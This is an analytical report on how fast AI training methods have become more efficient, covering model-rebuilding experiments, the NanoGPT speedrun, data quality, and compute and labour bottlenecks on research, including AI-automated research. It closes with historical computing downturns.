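In a February 2026 survey of this evidence, Anson Ho, the Epoch AI researcher who led the 2024 and 2025 papers, gave a best guess of 10× a year for all training, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×. In one of Ho's case studies, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored far higher than GPT-3 on an exam test after using about the same training compute, which implies a lower rate of 2× to 5× a year.

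| Estimate | Evidence | Growth per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 231 models, 2012–2023, pre-training | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Mertens and colleagues | 809 models, 2022–2025 | about 3.4× | not given |
| Ho and colleagues | 179 models on 38 tests | 6× | 1–50× |
| MIRI | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16× or 57× | 2–200× (forecast) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Inference prices of open models, 2024–2025 | 3× | 1.5–6.8× |
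| Anson Ho's judgement | Survey, with post-training | 10× | 2–50× |

The higher figures are hard to reconcile with the changes developers have made. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at 10× a year DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. Ho points out that the two designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large.

### Rebuilding old models

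Researchers can avoid some of these problems experimentally, by training old and new designs on the same text and measuring the difference. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did this with small language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They measured ability by loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next token.

Researchers began with a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with 3.6 million weights. They replaced one modern part at a time with an older one and measured how much more compute the model then needed. The two largest gains, 1.87× each, came from Adam, a rule for adjusting weights during training, and from rescaling numbers before each layer's main calculation instead of after it. A newer way of encoding word order gave 1.44×, and a newer activation function, which shapes each layer's output, gave 1.17×. Changes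 to the learning-rate schedule, which controls how fast the weights change as training goes on, gave less than 1.05×.

These gains overlap. Multiplying the gains from the four changes other than Adam gives a predicted total of 3.4×, but a transformer with all four old parts was only 1.33 times less efficient than the modern one. New parts often suit one another, so an old part does more harm in a modern design than it did in the design of its own time. Forecasters who multiply the gains reported in separate papers will therefore overestimate the total.

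These improvements were too small to explain the 22,000-fold gain that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated for 2012–2023. Even after Gundlach and colleagues added gains from other papers, the total was less than 100-fold. They found the rest of the gain when they changed the size of the models.

#### The transformer's growing lead

Before the transformer, the leading design was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one token at a time and carries a summary forward. Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes and fitted

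> loss = 1.9 + *A* / *C*^*α*

where *C* is training compute and 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The exponent *α* was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Ten times as much compute therefore removes 19% of the transformer's avoidable loss but only 14% of the LSTM's.

By these fits, this small difference multiplies the transformer's advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4 with every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute. The LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 26 times as much to reach 4.4.

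The four other changes hardly affected the exponent, and neither did Adam. They helped large and small models about equally.

#### Splitting compute between weights and text

The other gain that depends on scale came from correcting a mistake in how developers split their computing budgets between model size and training text. A developer with a fixed budget can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot of it. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI recommended putting most of any budget increase into a larger model, an approach called Kaplan scaling after the paper's first author. In 2022 DeepMind showed with its Chinchilla model that the number of weights and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion.

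At 2×10^23 FLOP, the Kaplan formula recommends training a model with about 370 billion weights on 90 billion tokens of text. The rule of 20 tokens per weight recommends about 41 billion weights and 820 billion tokens. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that better sizing improved training efficiency nearly 10× at this amount of compute. The two recommendations were much closer over the sizes that OpenAI had tested, which helps explain why nobody noticed the mistake for two years.

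#### The total and its uncertainty

Extended to 2×10^23 FLOP, the gains since the LSTM multiply to about 21,400:

| Change | Gain at 2×10^23 FLOP | Does it grow with scale? |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 846× | Yes |
| Better split between weights and text | nearly 10× | Yes |
| Mixture of experts | about 2× (from other papers) | Treated as constant |
| The smaller changes together | 1.33× | No |

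The top two rows make up 91% of the total on a logarithmic scale. For 2012–2023, when runs were smaller, the same method gives 6,930×, or 2.2× a year. Of this, 2,700× depends on scale, and the remaining 2.6× is only 9% a year.

The long extrapolation is the main weakness. The experiments took three days on eight old Nvidia chips and stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, so the total assumes that two fitted lines stay straight over another five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by changing the gap between the exponents by 25% either way. The total, originally 3,360×, then ranged from 485× to 35,860×. Spread over 11 years, that is 1.75× to 2.6× a year, so the yearly rate is much less uncertain than the total. The 2×10^23 FLOP figure is their trend value for notable models in 2025, and the largest run of that year, Grok 4's, used about 2,500 times as much.

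The results may also understate how well LSTMs can scale. Researchers have spent years learning how to enlarge transformers and very little time on enlarging LSTMs, so better methods could narrow the gap. Earlier studies mostly found that a model's design did not change the scaling exponent, though one on speech models found the same advantage for transformers. The finding that most gains depended on scale seems likely to hold up, since it appears in all of these tests, but the exact multiple will probably change.

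### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, provides a check at small scale. Contestants use eight H100s to train a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, with about 124 million weights, to a fixed loss on a fixed body of text, and the fastest run wins. Every record comes with its code and training history. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), used AI tools to estimate how many operations each record needed.

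If the competition's starting point represents 2019 methods, the FLOP needed fell about 30-fold by 2026, or 1.6× a year. Nearly all the time saved came from doing fewer operations. Fuller use of the chips and other software changes gave only about a 1.1× speedup over the whole competition, although the contest rewards any time saving.

The starting code was already well tuned, so earlier gains from better use of the chips could have been larger. Training the largest GPT-2 model cost $43,000 to $50,000 in 2019, and Karpathy repeated the training in 2024 for $672. Hardware had become about 10 times cheaper per operation, and Karpathy's run needed about a third of the operations. Better use of the chips accounts for the remaining factor of 2.1 to 2.5. Gundlach warns that some of these inputs could be off by a factor of four, so the true figure might be close to 1.

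At 10^18 FLOP, the experiments with old and new designs imply a gain of 1.58× a year for 2012–2023, which is close to the speedrun's rate, but partly by luck. For 2019–2023, the years that both cover, the experiments imply a total gain of only 2.85×, against 6.8× from the speedrun. Contestants also use tricks that suit one model size and one target, and the competition's founder expects some of them to fail at larger sizes. However, gains were nearly as large for a model with 350 million weights.

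### Better data or better algorithms

The speedrun keeps the training text the same, but much of the improvement may have come from better text, as Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Developers used to train on raw web pages. They now filter those pages heavily, pay experts to write examples and have models generate text for particular tasks. Surge AI, which sells training data, had revenue of over $1 billion around 2024, so developers presumably find such data useful. Millidge also sees signs that algorithms have begun to contribute more, including new forms of attention and a new rule for adjusting weights.

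Distillation can save a lot of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with 3% of the compute, not counting the compute used to train the larger model. The same omission probably explains why Microsoft ranks as the most efficient developer in Mertens and colleagues' data, since its small Phi models learned largely from text generated by other models.

Patel and Han directly compared the gains from better data and better training recipes in *pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They chose one public training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on every combination. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests because loss can't be compared fairly across different texts. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12.0 (1.51× a year), and six years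 of better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7 (1.24× a year).

Those two factors multiply to 44, but when measured together, the newest data and recipe cut the compute needed only about 15-fold, or 1.57× a year. Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, and their test scores do fit a simple sum fairly well. But the compute savings overlap a good deal, so the separate gains don't simply multiply, as with the parts of the transformer.

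This is the third small-scale result near 1.6× a year, but the agreement is partly a coincidence because each result counts different improvements. Patel and Han include better data but not the switch from LSTMs, Gundlach and colleagues include the switch but not data, and the speedrun excludes both.

The data result is only a limited guide to leading models. A small model has limited capacity, so it gains more from carefully selected text. A large model needs so much text that strict filtering would mean training it on the same pages dozens of times. The ten tests also favor models trained on educational text, which modern filters select. In addition, much research on model design was meant to keep very large training runs from breaking down rather than to save compute, and without it developers could not have used their extra chips.

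Gundlach is more sceptical about data quality. Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2 with a third to a quarter of the tokens, but OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on the same small collection about ten times. A good part of the saving came from using more text and training on it only once. For equal amounts of text, Gundlach puts the gain from quality at 2× to 4× over the whole period. This is consistent with a large comparison of web datasets that Gundlach and colleagues cite, in which most common datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another. Including both better data and better use of it raises the speedrun's rate from 1.6× to about 2.2× a year.

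Byrnes goes furthest in playing down new algorithms. Apart from the transformer and the correct split between weights and text, he estimates that improvements to the learning method itself have saved less than 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year. He puts most other progress into groups that don't compound in the same way. Some methods made it practical to process long texts. Others tune software to particular chips, and those gains stop once the chips are fully busy. Better data forms a group of its own. For Karpathy's 600-fold saving, he suggests

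> 6 (hardware) × 5 (algorithms) × 2.5 (tuning) × 8 (data) = 600

He offers this as a plausible split, not a measurement, and admits that he has never trained a language model.

Byrnes suspects that the higher rates company leaders quote include some gains twice. For example, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that better methods and more efficient use of hardware were worth about 4× a year. Suppose a developer buys more chips, and the larger network lowers utilisation from 60% to 40%. If engineers then bring it back to 60%, the company sees a 1.5× improvement, but in the growth identities utilisation has not changed, and the extra chips already appear under hardware. The same double counting happens when engineers adapt a model to a shorter number format that new chips support, because the chips' higher peak speed already includes the gain.

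The evidence does not show how much of the gain came from better data and how much from better algorithms, and there may be no single answer. Better data matters most when progress is measured by test scores, because developers can choose text that resembles the test. Algorithms and model sizing matter more when progress is measured by loss on ordinary text. Either way, the experiments make it unlikely that a steady stream of new algorithms alone produced a 3× gain each year.

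### The gap in post-training

None of these experiments covers post-training, the stage in which developers turn a text predictor into a useful assistant or agent. Most of the statistical estimates barely cover it either, because companies rarely publish how much compute they use for it. Post-training includes reinforcement learning, which produced the first reasoning models in 2024 and many of the gains since.

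There is little evidence on how much computation better training methods save. Epoch AI found that early reasoning models performed as well on science and mathematics tests as if they had been trained with about 10× more compute. A rough calculation from 2023 found that individual post-training techniques typically matched the effect of 5× to 30× more training compute. Anthropic once gave an informal figure of 3× a year without explaining it. All these gains apply to particular skills. Reasoning models also need far more inference compute for each answer, so saving training compute can raise running costs.

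Indirect evidence suggests that progress sped up in this period. On Ho and colleagues' scale, the best models improved by 0.35 units a year until about April 2024 and by 0.69 units a year afterwards. Growth in compute could account for part of this increase, and the change came some months before the first reasoning models. Still, an estimate that ends in 2023 and covers only pre-training is probably too low for 2026. That is the best reason to take a figure above 3× seriously, although nobody has reliably measured one.

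### When efficiency depends on scale

If the efficiency gain grows with the size of the run, effective compute depends on which old method is used as the reference. For example, the measured gain was 6.3× when the transformer used about 10^15 FLOP and 26× when it used 3×10^16.

| Transformer run | Physical compute (FLOP) | Effective compute, LSTM as reference | Effective compute, transformer as reference |
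|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 10^15 | 6.3×10^15 | 10^15 |
| Larger | 3×10^16 | 7.8×10^17 | 3×10^16 |
| **Growth** | **30×** | **124×** | **30×** |

Both runs use the same design, text and training recipe. With the LSTM as the reference, effective compute grows 124-fold, and an analyst would report that algorithmic efficiency had quadrupled. With the transformer as the reference, an equally correct calculation gives no change in efficiency.

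Measuring against an old reference can also show steady exponential progress over years in which nobody discovers anything. Gundlach and colleagues imagine developers who keep training the same mixture-of-experts transformer with ever more compute. Its efficiency would rise 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stay at 2× relative to a transformer without experts.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version of the problem. Let *A* be the quality of the available methods and *T* the training compute, and suppose that

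> ability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

As long as *A* is larger than *T*, ability equals *T*², so doubling the compute quadruples ability. An analyst who assumed the usual formula, *A* × *T*, would wrongly conclude that methods had become twice as good. If compute stopped growing, better methods would add nothing. This case is deliberately more extreme than the real world. Ho notes that models improved over the year before his survey without much growth in training compute. Better data can explain that improvement, but scale-dependent algorithms can't.

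Effective compute is still a usable measure if the reference and the size of the run are stated. A rate such as 3× a year describes a period when the compute of notable models grew about 4× a year. Part of the gain came from that growth, so the rate should not carry over unchanged to a period when compute grows slowly. At a fixed and fairly small amount of compute, the experiments show gains of about 1.6× a year, and the improvements that Gundlach and colleagues could identify as independent of scale account for only 1.09× a year. Post-training would raise these figures by an unknown amount.

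In *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, treats scale dependence as only weak evidence against forecasting from past progress. That seems right, because a new method with a better scaling exponent could appear at any time. Developers already have enough compute to benefit from it immediately, whereas the transformer's advantage became fully apparent only after years of growth in compute.

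## How the drivers depend on one another

Growth in spending, price-performance, utilisation and algorithmic efficiency is linked, although the growth identities multiply these factors as if each grew independently. Researchers find better training methods by running experiments on the same kinds of chips that train and serve models, and chip companies pay for each new design out of sales of earlier ones. A cut in spending therefore reduces hardware growth first and may slow the other factors later.

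### A model of research progress

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, treat experiment compute as the only input to better methods. They borrow an equation that economists use for the growth of ideas:

> yearly gain in *A* ∝ *A*^(1 − *β*) × *E*^*λ*

Here *A* is algorithmic efficiency and *E* is experiment compute. The exponent *λ* sets how much faster research goes with more compute. As *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* explains, a value below 1 means that parallel projects partly duplicate one another, so doubling the input less than doubles the pace. The exponent *β* sets how much harder ideas become to find as methods improve. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

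> growth rate of *A* ∝ *E*^*λ* / *A*^*β*

The growth rate can stay constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. If *A* grows too quickly, the bottom overtakes the top and progress slows. If it grows too slowly, the reverse happens. In the long run, therefore,

> growth rate of *A* = (*λ*/*β*) × growth rate of *E*

These are logarithmic rates, so half of 4× a year is 2× a year. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of about 0.95 for *λ*/*β* at OpenAI. At that value, algorithmic efficiency would grow almost as fast as experiment compute, and halving the growth rate of experiment compute would eventually halve that of algorithmic efficiency.

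The adjustment takes time. Suppose both exponents are 1 and both quantities have been growing 3× a year. If experiment compute then stays flat, researchers add the same amount to *A* every year, which is a shrinking share of the total. Algorithmic efficiency grows 2.1× in the first year, 1.5× in the second and 1.3× in the third. Whitfill and colleagues ignore this delay because they expect half of any adjustment to happen within months. That is reasonable while compute grows 4× a year, because half the adjustment then takes about six months. If compute growth fell to 1.5× a year, half the adjustment would take about 20 months.

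To link research to what models can do, they use the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon at 50% reliability is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a person. It doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. If it depends only on effective compute, *A* × *C*, where *C* is training compute, then

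> growth of time horizon = *γ* × (growth of *C* + growth of *A*)

where *γ* is the percentage rise in the time horizon when effective compute rises by 1%. If training and experiment compute both grow at the same rate, the long-run formula for *A* turns this into

> growth of time horizon = *γ* × (1 + *λ*/*β*) × growth of compute

The time horizon and OpenAI's research compute both grew at steady rates up to 2025, so *γ* must have been constant too. Growth in the time horizon is then proportional to growth in compute.

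### The test on Llama and Qwen

If *γ* is constant, a plot of time horizon against training compute, with both axes logarithmic, should be a straight line for models built with the same methods, and its slope should be the same for every model family. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two families that each come in several sizes trained with nearly identical methods.

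A single slope explained 91% of the variation across 30 data points when each combination of model family and test had its own starting level. The lines flattened slightly at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the ratio of weights to text changed with size. After a correction for this, the shared slope explained 95% of the variation. That slope was 0.454, so ten times as much compute multiplies the time horizon by about 2.8.

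Most of these time horizons are estimated indirectly from ordinary test scores. Whitfill and colleagues measured Llama on METR's own tasks, but less carefully than METR normally does. More importantly, the test holds methods fixed, so it can't show whether experiment compute produces better methods. The main evidence that it does is that compute and abilities rose together, but staff numbers also rose in those years.

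### One-month tasks in 2033

Whitfill and colleagues based their projection on OpenAI's own spending forecasts to 2030, as reported in September 2025, and assumed that growth then continues at the 2029–2030 rate. In this projection, compute grows at about its old pace until 2028 and then slows. Models reach 50% reliability on one-month tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 under the old trend. They reach 80% reliability seven years later than under the old trend.

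Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the growth they need falls in the slow period. If growth halved at the start of 2028, a milestone due in 2029 would arrive in 2030, but one due in 2033 would arrive in 2038. The flattening in the Llama and Qwen data could lengthen these delays. When Whitfill and colleagues let *γ* fall as compute rises, the delay for one-week tasks grew from two years to seven.

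Whitfill and colleagues describe the scenario as mainly illustrative, and it depends heavily on one company's forecast. It also assumes that computation per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate, although slower spending could also affect chip progress. The steady trend behind the model may have ended. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the improvement of AI models is accelerating. Unless compute growth sped up equally, the ratio that Whitfill and colleagues estimated from earlier years is now too low, and the milestones would come sooner on either path.

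### Research staff

The model's most doubtful assumption is that research labour doesn't limit progress. Whitfill and colleagues examine it by replacing experiment compute with a mixture of compute and labour, *L*:

> research input = *E*^(1 − *α*) × *L*^*α*

Using an estimate of 0.67 for *α* and staff growth of 1.6× a year at OpenAI, they calculate that halving compute growth would reduce time-horizon growth by about 45%, close to the 50% in the simpler model. They note that companies short of money would probably slow their hiring too, which would bring the figure closer to 50%.

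That small difference is misleading because most of the 45% comes directly from smaller training runs. The table applies their formulas to a case where compute growth falls from 4× to 2× a year while staff still grows 1.6× a year. The last row is the extreme case in which experiments need no compute.

| Research depends on | Algorithmic growth, compute at 4× | Algorithmic growth, compute at 2× | Fall in algorithmic growth | Fall in time-horizon growth |
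|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute only | 3.7× | 1.9× | 50% | 50% |
| Compute and staff | 2.1× | 1.7× | 30% | 43% |
| Staff only | 1.6× | 1.6× | none | 38% |

Time horizons respond almost as strongly in the last row as in the first, so they are weak evidence about whether research needs compute. The difference is large for algorithmic efficiency, where the loss is 30% instead of 50% when the model includes staff.

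The loss would matter even less if AI systems could do the work of researchers. If they multiplied research labour tenfold every year, algorithmic efficiency would grow 5.4× a year under the same formula, even if compute only doubled each year. But the formula assumes that enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute, and this is the main point of dispute.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reaches opposite conclusions about whether extra researchers can make up for missing chips, depending on the model used. In its baseline model they can, because compute and labour are good substitutes. In a second model, which accounts for the growing size of the experiments that leading AI models require, compute and labour hardly substitute for each other at all. The data on research compute and wages are too limited to choose between the two models.

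Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a case in between, which economists would write like this if both inputs had equal weight:

> research speed = (½ × compute^*ρ* + ½ × labour^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

With *ρ* = −0.2, the labour term approaches zero as labour becomes unlimited. If compute stays at its present level, set to 1, research speed approaches (½)^(−5) = 32 times today's. Forethought gives a limit of about 30. By the same formula, cutting compute to a tenth with labour unchanged would make research 3.6 times slower. In the staff model of Whitfill and colleagues, it would be about 2.1 times slower if *λ* is 1. These results suggest that a moderate loss of compute would slow research much less than proportionally.

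### When training runs crowd out experiments

Developers can also cut experiment compute without cutting their total. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that after growth in their total compute slows, developers could keep training compute growing 5× a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share.

Suppose a developer has 100 units of research compute and uses 10 for training and 90 for experiments, the split that Whitfill and colleagues assume in one of their checks. Suppose also that the total then grows only 2× a year while training compute grows 5×. After one year, training takes 50 of 200 units, leaving 150 for experiments. After two years, training takes 250 of 400 units, again leaving 150. In the third year, training would need 1,250 units, but the developer would have only 800. The models released in the first two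 years would show no sign of a slowdown, even though experiment compute would have grown 1.7× in the first year and not at all in the second.

Such a shortage would especially harm methods that help only in large runs. Gundlach and colleagues argue that limits on compute make these methods both less useful and harder to discover. For example, the Kaplan rule for splitting compute between model size and training text was faulty, but it looked nearly right at the sizes OpenAI had tested.

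### How much compute inventions have needed

The history of individual innovations suggests a weaker link between compute and algorithmic progress. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the compute used in the experiments that each original paper reported. Even a limit of either GPT-2's training compute or eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of them.

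The transformer is among the innovations that took little computation to develop. All the experiments in the paper that introduced it took about 4×10^19 FLOP on a machine with eight P100s. A single H100 at the speed Meta achieved with Llama 3 would finish them in 28 hours. A quarter of all the innovations needed almost no total computation because they did the same arithmetic more efficiently, though some of these had to be tested on many chips at once.

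Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments, preliminary work and many of the later tests that showed an idea still worked in larger models. They also exclude post-training and the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Barnett notes a bias in the other direction, because researchers under a limit would have used their compute more carefully or run their chips for longer.

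Innovations are also requiring more computation. Among those that needed a significant amount, the total per innovation grew 2.5× a year (95% interval 1.9× to 3.4×). If the trend continues, a typical innovation in this group will need 10^24 FLOP in 2028. This is consistent with improvements getting harder to find, but researchers may also have run bigger experiments simply because they had more chips.

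Barnett's result and the ideas-production model are easier to reconcile than they first appear. Barnett asks whether researchers with very little compute could still have invented things, and under the model they also could, because a fixed amount of compute keeps producing improvements forever. Those improvements do, however, get smaller relative to everything researchers have already found.

A shortage of chips may also change what researchers look for. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) uses DeepSeek-V3 as a case study because US export controls limited its developer's access to advanced chips. DeepSeek trained the model in 2.8 million chip-hours. Meta used 30.8 million, on better chips, for its largest Llama 3.1 model, which performed no better. DeepSeek's chief executive has said that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", not money.

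Scarcity achieved less than the elevenfold gap suggests. Llama 3.1 405B was an unusually inefficient model to compare with, and a large part of DeepSeek's saving came from its mixture-of-experts design, which Sanderson and colleagues class among the methods that help most at large scale. In their experiments with small models, methods that work at any scale gave a combined gain of up to 3.5×, while methods that depend on scale did harm at the smallest sizes. A shortage of compute would therefore probably shift research towards methods that work at any scale, which would soften the slowdown at least until researchers had found the easier improvements.

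### The research behind Moore's law

Chip progress also takes more and more research. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured research effort as chip companies' research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers. They found that keeping Moore's law going took about 18 times as much effort in 2014 as in 1971. Effort grew about 7% a year, while the number of transistors on a chip grew 41% a year.

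In the equation for algorithmic progress, these rates make *λ*/*β* about 5 for chips, compared with 0.95 for algorithms. This affects how quickly progress fades once research stops growing. If research input had been growing by a factor *g* a year and then stays flat,

> years until the growth rate halves = 1 / (*λ* × ln *g*)

With *λ* = 1 in both cases, if experiment compute has been tripling every year and then stops growing, growth in algorithmic efficiency halves after 11 months. If chip research stops growing, growth in transistor numbers takes about 15 years to halve, because chip companies had sustained it with much slower growth in research.

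That contrast is too favourable to today's chips. The historical figures end before the AI boom, and companies have probably increased research on AI hardware much faster than 7% a year since then. If that research has been growing 50% a year, the halving time falls to two and a half years. Cutting a company's research budget would also slow progress immediately, rather than gradually as a flat budget would.

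Chip sales pay for chip research. If spending on AI chips levelled off, the research budgets of Nvidia and its suppliers would probably level off too, and price-performance would then improve more slowly.

The strength of the effect depends on who else buys from each supplier. AI chips use only a small share of the most advanced logic wafers, so makers of phones and laptops would still pay for much of the research on smaller transistors. AI companies buy nearly all advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, so far fewer other customers would help pay for research on those. The effects would take several years to reach buyers, because designers and manufacturers begin work on a new generation long before they sell it. For the same reason, the results of the extra research that the boom has paid for since 2023 have yet to reach buyers.

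### AI systems as researchers

If AI systems did a large part of research, they could offset a slowdown in compute or hiring. METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun by measuring the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI agent and human researchers make equal progress. The agent makes more progress than the researchers on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

METR first interviewed two frequent contributors, whose answers suggested that shortening the training time by 1% takes a person about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500. METR then ran six AI agents, starting from the March 2026 record of about 86 seconds. Repeat measurements showed that the apparent progress of two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, came only from picking out lucky runs. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements. The six agents' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,000.

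At $2,500 per percent, the top figure is worth an improvement of 1.2%, or about one second. METR concludes that agents working alone did not dramatically speed up progress on this task. The test didn't cover people working with AI help, who could be much more productive. Developers have also released stronger models since.

Experiments accounted for 70–90% of the cost of most runs by METR's agents. The agents had constant access to four servers of H100s and probably used them wastefully, but the result still shows that an AI researcher, unlike a human one, needs chips to think as well as to run experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists inference compute and experiment compute as separate bottlenecks. Replacing human researchers with AI could therefore make research more dependent on compute.

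AI is starting to help design chips as well. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system found a simpler version of an arithmetic circuit for an upcoming TPU. METR warns that reports about AlphaEvolve and similar systems are biased towards successes, which makes it hard to infer a general rate from them.

Companies' own figures show a big increase in coding activity. Anthropic's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as their 2021 to 2025 average. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that, for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the share of working days on which contributors completed a piece of code that would take very high effort rose from about 2% to 8% in a year. The Codex measure is better evidence than the amount of code because it accounts for difficulty, but neither figure measures how quickly models improve.

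Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, although AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved. In late November, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in the lab's recent progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

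Both statements could be true. If ideas keep getting harder to find, AI could contribute a great deal and still only keep progress at its old rate. The October finding deserves more weight for now because it came from a formal study of acceleration, while the November remark came from an interview and gave no comparison with what people would have achieved without AI. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop organised by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found agreement that companies already use AI to speed up their research, but no consensus on how much difference it will make.

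### The limits of parallel research

Even very capable AI researchers might not speed up progress in proportion to their number. Two research teams that discover the same algorithm have produced little more than one team would have, whereas a factory with twice the workers and machines can make twice as many goods. Trammell argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Epoch AI, 2026) that standard models handle this badly. They assume that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the pace of progress, but they still let progress become arbitrarily fast with enough researchers.

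Trammell proposes that the tools available at any time for dividing up work and combining the results limit how many researchers can do useful work. If the limit is 10,000 AI agents, a million agents achieve no more than 10,000 would. One cause is that some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and a training run is itself a long sequence of steps. More chips allow more experiments at once, but only faster chips or better methods shorten each one. The other cause is that agents have to coordinate to avoid repeating one another's work and to learn from one another's results.

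The ceiling can rise as tools improve. If it rises at least as fast as the number of AI researchers, the ceiling makes no difference. If it rises more slowly, progress still accelerates, but later. If it rises slowly enough, automation makes growth faster, but growth doesn't keep accelerating. AI agents have some advantages over people because they can share code and records instantly and don't need years of training, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Nobody has measured how fast the ceiling rises. Trammell suggests measuring it by giving a fixed problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, to larger and larger groups of agents.

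Poor parallelisation would also reduce how much a loss of chips slows research. With *λ* = 0.5, a developer that lost a fifth of its experiment compute would see its research slow by only about 11%, and perhaps less if it dropped its least promising experiments first.

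## Past downturns and computing

Spending on computing has collapsed several times, and the record gives some idea of which drivers of growth suffered. The best-known claim is that downturns made no difference. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil plotted computing power per dollar from the 1890 US census onwards. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he describes "a smooth progression for 110 years" with no trace of the Great Depression or the world wars.

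The investor Steve Jurvetson agrees in *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009), but adds that computer companies' sales and profits can swing wildly while the long-term trend continues. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to one of Kurzweil's books, treats recessions as a weak cycle, after which the economy returns to the path it would have followed without them.

### The Great Depression

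The claim about the 1930s rests on very few machines. *The Progress of Computing*, an early version of William Nordhaus's long price series, lists only three from 1930 to 1938. The table shows the inflation-adjusted cost of a calculation on these and a few machines from nearby years, relative to the cost for a clerk working by hand in 1890.

| Year | Machine | Cost of a calculation (clerk = 1) |
|---|---|---|
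| 1907 | Adding Tabulator | 0.05 |
| 1929 | Burroughs Class 16 | 4.6 |
| 1933 | IBM 601 | 0.15 |
| 1935 | Marchant Model M | 0.56 |
| 1938 | Zuse Z1 | 2.0 |
| 1939 | Zuse Z2 | 0.63 |
| 1943 | Colossus | 0.007 |

The list mixes office machines with experimental prototypes, so the price changes it shows around the Depression don't mean much. By its figures, computing became 31 times cheaper between 1929 and 1933, then almost 14 times more expensive between 1933 and 1938.

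Nordhaus's averages suggest that there was little growth in computing power per dollar for the Depression to interrupt. The early version of his paper finds that it fell by 0.6% a year between 1900 and 1940. The later version, *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, finds gains of around 3% a year before the 1940s, about the same as in the rest of the economy. It treats 1900 to 1939 as a single period, so its average does not isolate the 1930s. Nordhaus found data on 32 technologies from before 1940 but considers only 12 of them reasonably reliable. Estimates of an early machine's performance can differ by a factor of three.

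The data are too rough to have revealed a pause in progress. If computing power per dollar was growing 3% a year, five years without progress would leave it only 14% below its trend. Kurzweil believes it doubled every three years early in the century. Even at that rate, a five-year halt would leave a 3.2-fold gap, which is about the size of the measurement error. On a logarithmic graph covering a trillionfold improvement, that gap would take up about 4% of the height.

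Nordhaus estimates that rapid progress in computing began around 1944. Governments at war paid for much of it, including Colossus, a British code-breaking machine. Inventors kept working in the late 1930s, but the price series cannot show whether the Depression slowed them.

### Chip sales after the dot-com boom

The 2001 crash is much better documented. World chip sales grew 37% in 2000 to $204 billion, according to CIOL's *Chip sales continue slide*. They fell to $139 billion in 2001, according to Vision Systems Design's *SIA reports $139 billion in sales for 2001 global chip market*.

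Investment in factories also fell. In the table below, the preliminary capital spending figure comes from Vision Systems Design's *Gartner Dataquest says 2002 marks the beginning of the road to recovery* (2002) and the equipment figures from Semiconductor Digest (2002). Electronics Online's *Silicon industry revenues fell to $10.4 billion in 2001* (2002) gives the area of silicon wafers shipped, which measures output without the effect of prices.

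| Worldwide | 2000 | 2001 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | $204 billion | $139 billion | −32% |
| Chip makers' capital expenditure | $62 billion | $44 billion | −29% |
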